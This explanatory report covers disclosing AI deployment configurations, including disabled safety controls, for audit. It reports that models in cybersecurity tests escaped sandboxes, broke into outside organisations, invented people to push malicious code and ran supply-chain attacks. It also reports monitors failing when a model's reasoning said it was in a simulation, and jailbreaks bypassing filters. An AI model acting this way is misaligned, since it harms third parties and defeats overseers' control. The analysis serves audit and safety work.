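# Disclosing how AI systems are actually configured, including disabled safety controls, for external audit

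## What makes up a deployed AI system

Configuration disclosure is the practice of giving auditors, regulators or the public a dated record of the settings an AI system actually runs with, including any safety measures that are off or weaker than usual. A chatbot or coding assistant consists of a trained model and the software around it: standing instructions, filters, rules that pass some requests to another model, permissions to use tools, logs, and a list of who may use which version. Disclosure is needed because a company can change any of these without changing the product's name.

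Together these parts make up the deployment configuration, which is everything that determines how the running system behaves for a given group of users. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), similarly counts prompts and searchable databases as parts of an AI system along with the model, because these strongly affect what the system can do. The system's safety controls are the parts that are meant to prevent, limit or detect harm.

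On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's page for software developers, the two products have the same capabilities, price and technical limits. They differ in their filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, presents them as "two configurations" of one new model.

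### The model and its training

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Training produces many versions, or snapshots, and the developer picks one to release. When the developer keeps the weights private, as Anthropic does, nobody else can alter them. Cloud providers such as Amazon or Google only sell access, and business customers only choose among the versions on offer. Training a new version is slow, but a developer can switch an existing model name to a different snapshot almost instantly. For this reason, developers also offer pinned snapshots, which are names that always refer to the same weights. An app's users see a product name and would have to guess from the answers that the model had changed.

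Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Its effects are in the weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both have it, and no customer or user can switch it off in a menu, although a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) may bypass it. To find out what a model could do for someone who had bypassed it completely, testers use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic gave one to experts who probed it for help with biological and chemical weapons. That version still tended somewhat to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, and it came from an earlier snapshot than the one Anthropic released. Mythos 5 lacks filters that Fable 5 has, but it keeps its safety training, so it is not a helpful-only model.

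Changing a model's safety training requires more training, and developers sometimes address a problem without waiting for that. Anthropic found that a new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, its chat site, and left changes to the model itself for future releases. A business that accesses the model outside claude.ai writes its own instructions, so it presumably does not benefit from the rewritten ones.

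### Instructions, filters and routing

Those standing instructions are the system prompt, which the operator of a product gives the model before the user's first message. The operator may be the model's developer, running its own app, or a business that has built a product on the model. The operator can rewrite the prompt as quickly as any other text, and users normally never see it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. Nearly every product had at least one instruction that protected users, and roughly 40% had at least one that worked against them, such as an order never to admit to being an AI language model. They also describe a case in Shanghai in which a court sent two developers to prison for writing prompts that bypassed the ethical limits of an AI companion app. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reference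 page links to the published prompt that Anthropic's own apps use. Other firms that build products on Fable 5 decide whether to publish the prompts they write.

Classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block or flag prohibited content. In Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, a probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while working. The probe sends anything suspicious to a second language model, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as what the user types, so a document that the user never read closely can trigger a block.

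A classifier in effect gives each request a score, and the threshold is the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch. Customers and users cannot change the threshold, but the developer can, and fairly quickly. After researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced it on June 30, three weeks after launch. Anthropic said the new classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more ordinary coding work.

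In August Anthropic loosened a different filter, the one on biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. The product was still called Fable 5. According to the help page, the change took effect on August 6 on Anthropic's own apps and platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a time, two customers could therefore both buy Fable 5 and get different biology filters. A user might notice fewer blocks, but hardly anyone could work out from that which rule had changed.

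Businesses can also fail to notice the blocks themselves. Their software connects to a model through an API, an interface for programs, which returns a refusal as a technically successful response. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss it, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Customers can also record a separate field in the response that identifies the policy area behind the block.

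Routing determines what happens after a block. Fallback means passing a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. The Claude apps do this automatically unless the user turns switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation. At launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice and a label naming the model that had answered. However, one launch-day limit, on help with building rival AI models, was invisible to users, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* pointed out.

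On the API, a refusal stands unless the business customer has set up fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer can name up to three substitute models in order, or accept a default routing that Anthropic keeps on its own servers and can revise without any change to the customer's code. After a conversation falls back, the API may send later messages straight to the substitute for about an hour without trying Fable 5. The response still names the model that produced it, so a customer who logs that field can tell which model answered, but the customer's own users can't unless the customer tells them. Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model produced each answer. However, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks* page, Inspect ignores the fallback setting on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and issues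 a warning.

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. In the rest, the Fable 5 name covers two models, so Anthropic treats Fable 5's overall behaviour in its system card as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's.

### Tools, permissions and monitoring

A language model by itself only produces text. To search the web, run a program or change a file, it needs software that acts on that text. The choice of tools, the files and accounts they can reach, and their internet access all affect how much damage a bad answer can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both support running code and storing notes in a memory. The business customer usually decides which tools to attach and what they can access, but sometimes the user does, by connecting an email account or approving a command. These are ordinary settings that can be changed in seconds. Users know which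 permissions they have granted, but they generally cannot see what the model can reach in a product that someone else has assembled.

Restrictions in this layer matter because models do not reliably stay within them. During internal use before release, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions to finish a task about as often as an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In at least one case, parallel copies of the model that shared computing resources used aggressive tactics against one another to complete their assigned math problems. The system prompt can also undo some of the caution in this layer without changing any permissions. One prompt that Lin and colleagues collected told the model to assume that a command had worked if the expected output did not appear.

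Monitoring can catch what a check on a single request would miss, such as an attack split into many harmless-looking questions. It depends on data retention, meaning how long the company keeps conversations and who may review them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with automated review of the stored text, even when the models run on other companies' clouds. For a limited period, however, eligible business customers can use Fable 5 with zero data retention in their internal applications. Their requests still pass through the real-time classifiers, but no stored record remains for later review. Anthropic configures monitoring partly through arrangements with individual customers, and users see no change on their screens when it does. An employee of one of those customers would probably learn of the exception only from their employer.

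### One model, several systems

The remaining layer is access, meaning who gets which version. For the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's launch plan listed four groups outside the company.

| Group | Filters | A flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| General public, in the Claude apps | All on | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |
| Businesses, through the API | All on | Refusal, unless the business has set up a fallback |
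| Partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software | Cybersecurity filters lifted | Cybersecurity requests reach the full model |
| Selected biology researchers (planned at launch) | Biology and chemistry filters lifted, cybersecurity filters on | Biology requests reach the full model |

The public and business groups used Fable 5, and the Glasswing partners used Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic described the biology version in one passage as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed and in another as access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's descriptions of the Glasswing version also seem to differ. In the post, Anthropic calls it the same model "with cyber safeguards lifted", which suggests that the biology filters stay on, but in the developer documentation it describes Mythos 5 as lacking the safety classifiers altogether. The documentation may just be loosely worded,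 but an outsider can't tell, and an auditor who asked only for the product name would not find out which filters a partner's requests pass through.

The developer controls access, though governments can force it to restrict that access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export-control order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, logged a last reply at 9:57 that evening and an error message at 9:59. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with the new cybersecurity classifier in place.

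Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including before release. Stix and colleagues point out that an internally deployed system may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version sold to customers, and that some staff may have privileged access to it. Mythos 5 went through extensive internal use. In an internal deployment, the developer sets every layer and employs every user, so no customer can notice a change. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little about internal deployments is public.

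### Who asks about configuration

Business customers ask because they have tested their products on a particular model and need to know that they are still using the same one. External auditors are independent bodies that check a company's claims using information the public does not have. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did similar work on Mythos 5 when it tested how far the model could automate AI research. Government institutes, such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, examine models and safeguards for risks to national security and public safety. CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June change. Regulators ask so that they can check whether a company is obeying the law. Academic researchers and ordinary users also ask, mostly by trying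 the product and reporting what happens. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that such outsiders typically see only inputs and outputs, while a developer's own teams can look inside the system.

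## What it means for a safety control to be disabled

A disabled control is a safety control that is part of a system's normal or described configuration but is off, weakened or not applied for some users, uses or periods. Whether a control counts as disabled depends on whether the running system is compared with the product that the public uses, the company's written policy, or the configuration that testers examined.

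Whether a filter counts as disabled can depend on which of these baselines it is compared with. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. Nothing is missing compared with the public product, which now uses the looser filter, but that filter is weaker than the one Anthropic launched in June. The Glasswing partners lack cybersecurity filters that the public has, but Anthropic's launch plan provided for that.

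None of the baselines is enough alone. Comparing a system with the public product won't reveal a control that the company has weakened for everybody, and the comparison is impossible for an internal prototype that has no public version. Written policy is the only baseline that would reveal a control the company promised and never built, but a company could shorten its list of disabled controls by writing more exceptions into the policy. Comparing a system with the tested configuration shows whether the safety evidence still applies. However, testers often examine a model with its filters off, and compared with that configuration, a product with no filters would appear to have no disabled controls.

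It seems best to count a control as disabled if it is missing or weaker compared with any one of these baselines, and to record which one. An entry might read "cybersecurity filters off for Glasswing partners, compared with the public product; allowed by the launch plan". Calling a control disabled in this sense doesn't imply wrongdoing. A control that runs as designed but misses something isn't disabled, since every filter has gaps and would otherwise count as disabled. For example, Fable 5's cybersecurity filters were on but had a gap when researchers at Amazon got past them.

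### Six states

An auditor also needs to know how a control is disabled, because that determines where the evidence will be. A control was *never installed* if a baseline includes it but nobody put it into the system. It is *switched off* if someone deliberately turned it off for a whole product or test. A *weakened* control still runs but stops less than it did, because a threshold or instruction has changed. A *waived* control is on for most people but off for particular customers. A control has *failed unnoticed* when staff believe it is on but it isn't working. An *unattended* control works and raises alerts, but nobody acts on them.

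A control that was never installed counts as disabled only if one of the baselines includes it. A small company that has never promised to monitor its chatbot, and doesn't, lacks monitoring but has not departed from any baseline, though its customers may worry just as much. If the company's policy promises monitoring, the missing monitoring is a disabled control.

These states overlap, since waiving a filter for one customer means switching it off for that customer's account. The distinction is still useful because an auditor would see in the system's settings that a filter was off for everyone, whereas a waiver may appear only in a contract or an approval form. An auditor could also detect a changed threshold from the settings if someone had kept the old value, but the settings would look normal for a monitor that nobody was watching.

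### The evaluations of July 2026

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

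Both companies had turned controls off because they wanted to measure how well a model could attack computers, and a filter that blocks attacks would distort the results. OpenAI ran its test without the classifiers it uses in its products, and with models it had made less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. It wrote that other deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". In a technical report in August, OpenAI added that the models had lacked its production system prompts and its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a commercial product, so the same name referred to versions with and without these controls. The other was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so its nearest baseline is OpenAI's usual production setup.

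Anthropic's tests likewise ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models. The models kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have access, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using, knew. The access resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies.

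| Control | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Switched off | Switched off |
| Refusals | Weakened | On |
| Instructions | A test prompt in place of the production prompts | A test prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access |
| Network restriction | On, until the models got past it | Believed to be on, but open |
| Monitoring | Security alerts on; little monitoring of the models' reasoning in research work | Usual monitoring switched off; transcripts kept |

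Most of these entries fit one of the states easily, but the network restrictions are harder to classify. OpenAI had a restriction, and its models got past it. According to the technical report, models had already found a route to the internet by May 26, when an internal team noticed some of the disallowed access, and models in the cybersecurity tests found a way out on July 8. When the models escaped, the restriction was a control with a gap. After that, OpenAI was relying on a restriction that no longer worked, so it had failed unnoticed, at least by the people who could have stopped the tests. Anthropic's models had no barrier to get past. A record of OpenAI's network settings could have been accurate at first and then gone out of date, whereas a record of Anthropic's would have been wrong from the start.

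OpenAI's security monitoring was almost unattended, although someone did read the alerts. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made fixes, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. It shut this test down only after a further alert on July 19. An auditor would have learned more by asking what responders had to do after reading an alert than by asking whether anyone read the alerts.

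OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that its models write as they work. Before the incident, it had focused this monitoring on models that its staff used for coding, and it seems never to have installed the monitor for research work such as this test of hacking ability. Whether the monitor counts as disabled depends on what OpenAI had told people. Someone who knew only that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning would probably have assumed that the monitoring covered the test.

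Anthropic's review gives an idea of how long a wrong setting can last. It covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic began looking on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were against the same organisation. This rate counts only the runs that ended in a break-in. An auditor of the control would want the number of other runs in which the network was open and the model did not use it, which Anthropic does not give.

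The information had been available for about three months, and it took roughly a day to find once somebody looked. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either.

### Monitoring without stored data

A control can also stop working because the company has removed something it depends on. Monitoring that looks for patterns across many requests doesn't work under zero data retention, because there is no stored record to search. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Stolen accounts are another example, since a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time.

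Anthropic knew customers would dislike its 30-day retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said the rule could "pose real risks to our business success". In September, Anthropic explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that its exception for eligible customers also covered Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, and would last only until a replacement was ready. OpenAI never stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it acknowledged that its existing checks for zero-retention customers assessed each interaction separately.

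Zero data retention counts as a waived control, even though nobody has touched the monitor, the customer has chosen a privacy option, and the provider's published terms allow it. The provider has broken no promise, but monitoring for patterns does not work for these customers as it does for those whose data the provider keeps. An attacker gains just as much from a monitor with no data as from one that someone has switched off. An auditor is less likely to skip the entry for this setting if it reads "monitoring across requests: off" than if it reads "zero data retention: on", which looks like a privacy feature.

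In 2026, both companies introduced alternatives that keep the records but can leave them with the customer. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1 and opened it as a public beta in November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. In Anthropic's system, prompts and answers stay in the customer's own cloud account for 30 days, and the customer holds the encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert with details and decides how to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see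 the data. OpenAI similarly receives only the type and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

Where a customer has such a system running, monitoring across requests no longer counts as disabled. An auditor would still need to check what it covers. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's arrangement does not automatically apply to data stored by some other features, such as uploaded files, batch job results and managed agent sessions. The terms can also differ between customers. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for specific customers after written notice. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs, which its staff do not review unless the law requires it.

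A bigger change is that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out to security managers. If a customer leaves its queue unread, the monitor is unattended, and Anthropic may be unable to tell. Even a diligent customer could have trouble judging an alert. Exame reports that the alerts leave out the original prompts and answers, and that the customer's staff cannot directly read the stored records, although they may have copies elsewhere. Sometimes the misuse will also come from inside the customer's company. An auditor therefore needs to ask the customer, as well as check the developer's records, to establish the state of this control.

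### Relaxed filters and negotiated exemptions

Cloud providers also let customers change the filters. Microsoft, for example, adds its own content filters to the models it sells access to, including OpenAI's. Microsoft says that by default these block medium- and high-severity content in four categories of harm, in both prompts and answers. Any customer can set the filters to block only high-severity content. Turning them partly or fully off requires approval, which Microsoft gives only to customers who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. There can be good reasons to ask for this, such as when a company that moderates violent posts needs a model that will read them.

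A filter that Microsoft has allowed an approved customer to turn off is a waived control. With Microsoft's approval, a customer can also set a filter to "annotate only", so that it labels harmful content but doesn't block it. Detection is then still on, but it is unattended if the customer's software ignores the labels. Approved customers can also have Microsoft's abuse monitoring modified. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

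The changed threshold is harder to classify because every customer may move it, so the whole range of settings could count as the normal configuration. But someone who uses a product built on Microsoft's service, and who has read about the default filters, would be wrong about what the product blocks. It therefore seems better to record the filter as weakened compared with the default and let the auditor decide how much that matters, although there is a fair concern that listing permitted choices could fill a disclosure with trivia. An auditor who relied on Microsoft's approval forms would miss the change, because the customer never had to fill one in.

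Military customers negotiate exemptions of their own. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) draws on contract documents that the outlet obtained from the US Department of Defense through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language, and the department says the phrase appears in no active contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The February 27 agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all the text under it.

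If OpenAI had supplied such a model, its refusals would be a control weakened for one customer. The documents do not establish that anyone built or delivered it, so for now an auditor could ask about it but could not list it as a disabled control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant little or no safeguarding. That may be right, but a model that rarely refuses could still run behind filters and monitoring.

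There is further evidence of exemptions on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI service, though the reports are not entirely consistent. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI was offering the same ChatGPT that other people use, with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some model-level restrictions. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's deal had lifted many of the usual restrictions on use but kept some safeguards.

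The accounts may conflict, or they may be about different things. A usage restriction can be only a contract term, such as the clause in OpenAI's classified agreement against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Such a term limits what the customer may do but doesn't change the software. Lifting it disables a safety control only if a filter, a refusal or a reviewer had been enforcing it. By that test, the changes at Google and xAI would count as waived controls if Albergotti's unnamed sources are right, but OpenAI's might not.

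### Known to be off, or wrongly believed to be on

Switching off, weakening or waiving a control is usually a deliberate decision, and a company that wants to be open can record those decisions in a list of intended exceptions. If Anthropic had given an auditor such a list before its tests in the spring, the list would have included the classifiers and the monitoring, and it would have been correct. It would have left out the open network, because nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew about it. An auditor who also read the test prompt would have found apparent confirmation that there was no internet access, because the people who wrote the prompt believed that too.

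The controls that Anthropic knew were off also made it more dangerous that another was off without its knowledge. Anthropic wrote that running such tests without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Without the classifiers and monitoring, safety depended mainly on the model's training and the network restriction. An auditor who sees a long list of intentionally disabled controls should therefore look more closely at the controls not on it, and ask how anyone knows that they work. In Anthropic's case, checking every route to the internet before the tests began would probably have exposed the problem.

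It also matters who wrongly believes that a control is working as expected. A business that has moved Microsoft's threshold knows what it did, but a company that buys the business's product may think the default still applies. Similarly, a bank knows if it has stopped reading its alerts, but the developer may not. For each control that a company reports as on, an auditor needs to know who last confirmed it, when, and whether they tested the running system or only read a description of it.

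## Why a test result holds only for the configuration tested

Developers and government institutes test AI models with safeguards off to estimate what the models could do, and with safeguards on to estimate what users can get from them. Neither result can substitute for the other. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack with its filters off, a bank still doesn't know whether a criminal with an ordinary account could use that model against it, because the filters might block the first request. A public product that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack may run on a model that can't carry one out, or on a highly capable model whose filters someone could later bypass.

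AISI measures both models' capabilities and their safeguards, but in different units. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. For safeguards, AISI measured how long its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though the testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. There is no obvious way to combine a success rate with a number of hours, so anyone judging the risk from a product needs both figures.

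Tests with the safeguards off also differ from one another. The tester may have removed only the classifiers, or the production system prompt too, or may be using a helpful-only model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains results from several configurations. OpenAI ran its most difficult prompts without "system-level safeguards" and ran its jailbreak tests on the main model alone, which it acknowledges covers only "one layer" of the protection. It tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. A reader who compares two tables may therefore be comparing two different systems. OpenAI also notes that some scores for older models come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. On September 22, almost three weeks after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark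 of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

### The AI Security Institute's results

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models to compare two simulated networks. It left internet access open so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the scope of the exercise and were directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code.

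Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

Other settings probably mattered too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. OpenAI notes in its account that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were not. But AISI acknowledges that it never specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It also found that agents misbehaved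 in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

All this is weak evidence about Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. AISI writes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. Anthropic later ran Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers over transcripts of the three break-ins it had disclosed in July, and they flagged every one within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One flag is enough to end a session. The classifiers probably reacted to the prompt, which described a hacking exercise, but when Anthropic showed them only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns. The Glasswing partners' version of Mythos 5 lacks those classifiers, so it is closer to what AISI tested, although the partners' instructions, tools and monitoring presumably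 differ.

In September, AISI published a test for the same kind of attack, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the cybersecurity classifiers off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. All the targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

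Several features of the test design affect those percentages. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted methods already seemed to be failing. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI adds in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that some runs used up their budget before an attack could finish, which would make the rates too low, and that it tested GPT-5.5 on fewer variations. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, and nobody knows how much that changed its behaviour.

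The 29.2% does not estimate what happens when someone uses Astra in ChatGPT, because the public version runs behind classifiers designed to block such attacks. OpenAI also monitors all public use in which the model has access to tools, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its users or developer intended. The test still gives good reason to think that Astra itself is more prone to attack than its predecessors, so preventing attacks depends more on those controls than before.

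OpenAI and AISI got opposite results when they compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation, which used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. In AISI's test, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be correct, since most of OpenAI's tasks were presumably ordinary programming, while AISI's was a hacking exercise that had stalled. An auditor who had read only OpenAI's figures might not think to watch Astra more closely during security work.

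A test result also depends on how the test environment is configured. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The models' safeguards were off, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that some of the network's defences were off too. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

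OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a reasonable answer to customers worried about the product, but it doesn't affect AISI's finding, which was about what the model can do without those safeguards.

### The model version and the instructions

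Changing the model can also change the result a great deal, even when everything else stays roughly the same. In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer study of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, including a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. The study recreated the situation behind the most serious break-in, in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, and tested eight models in it.

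Each model got a capture-the-flag task, in which an attacker has to find a hidden piece of data. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on an imitation internet that an AI auditor built for the test. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In a separate scenario, the models did ordinary coding work, and Anthropic counted attempts to escape the sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in.

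| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Applying Mythos 5's result on the hacking task to its successor, Mythos 5.1, would overestimate the rate of harm by a factor of about two and a half. The models' ranking also changes with the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 was in the middle on the hacking task but the worst at staying in its sandbox.

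Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact figures. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and presumably responded to what each model did, so the models didn't face identical tests. The environment was also fake, as the models sometimes concluded. Anthropic reports 150 runs in the hacking scenario but doesn't make clear whether that is per model or in total. If it is the total, each model had only about 19 runs. The gap between 82% and 33% would still be hard to attribute to chance, but smaller gaps could easily be due to it.

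A test report that gives only a model's name may not identify which version was tested. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that its staff found more usable, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The released version's training had left out some exercises that reward a model for giving up when something legitimately blocks a task, and Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. In a test scenario that imitated the Hugging Face attack, the ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

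A well-known mix-up of this kind concerned quality rather than safety. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. However, the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that developers could not download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but not prominently, and LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer. When LMArena later ranked the downloadable version, it came in around 32nd.

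A model's instructions can matter as much as its version. Anthropic took a transcript in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, restarted the model from points within it, and counted how often it went on to access or attack the company's system. It did so about 69% of the time with nothing changed, and about 23% of the time with an added banner saying that access was not permitted. With a more forceful note in the user's instructions, it never did. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a similarly large effect in screening job applications. Clear rules about who could change a decision, kept separate from the text of the CVs, cut the rate at which models obeyed unauthorised insiders from about 65% to 1%. They treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts and permissions.

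A monitor's performance also depends on what it reads. In the malicious-package incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. An auditor who knew only that the monitor was on could not have predicted which result it would give.

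### When some accounts are exempt

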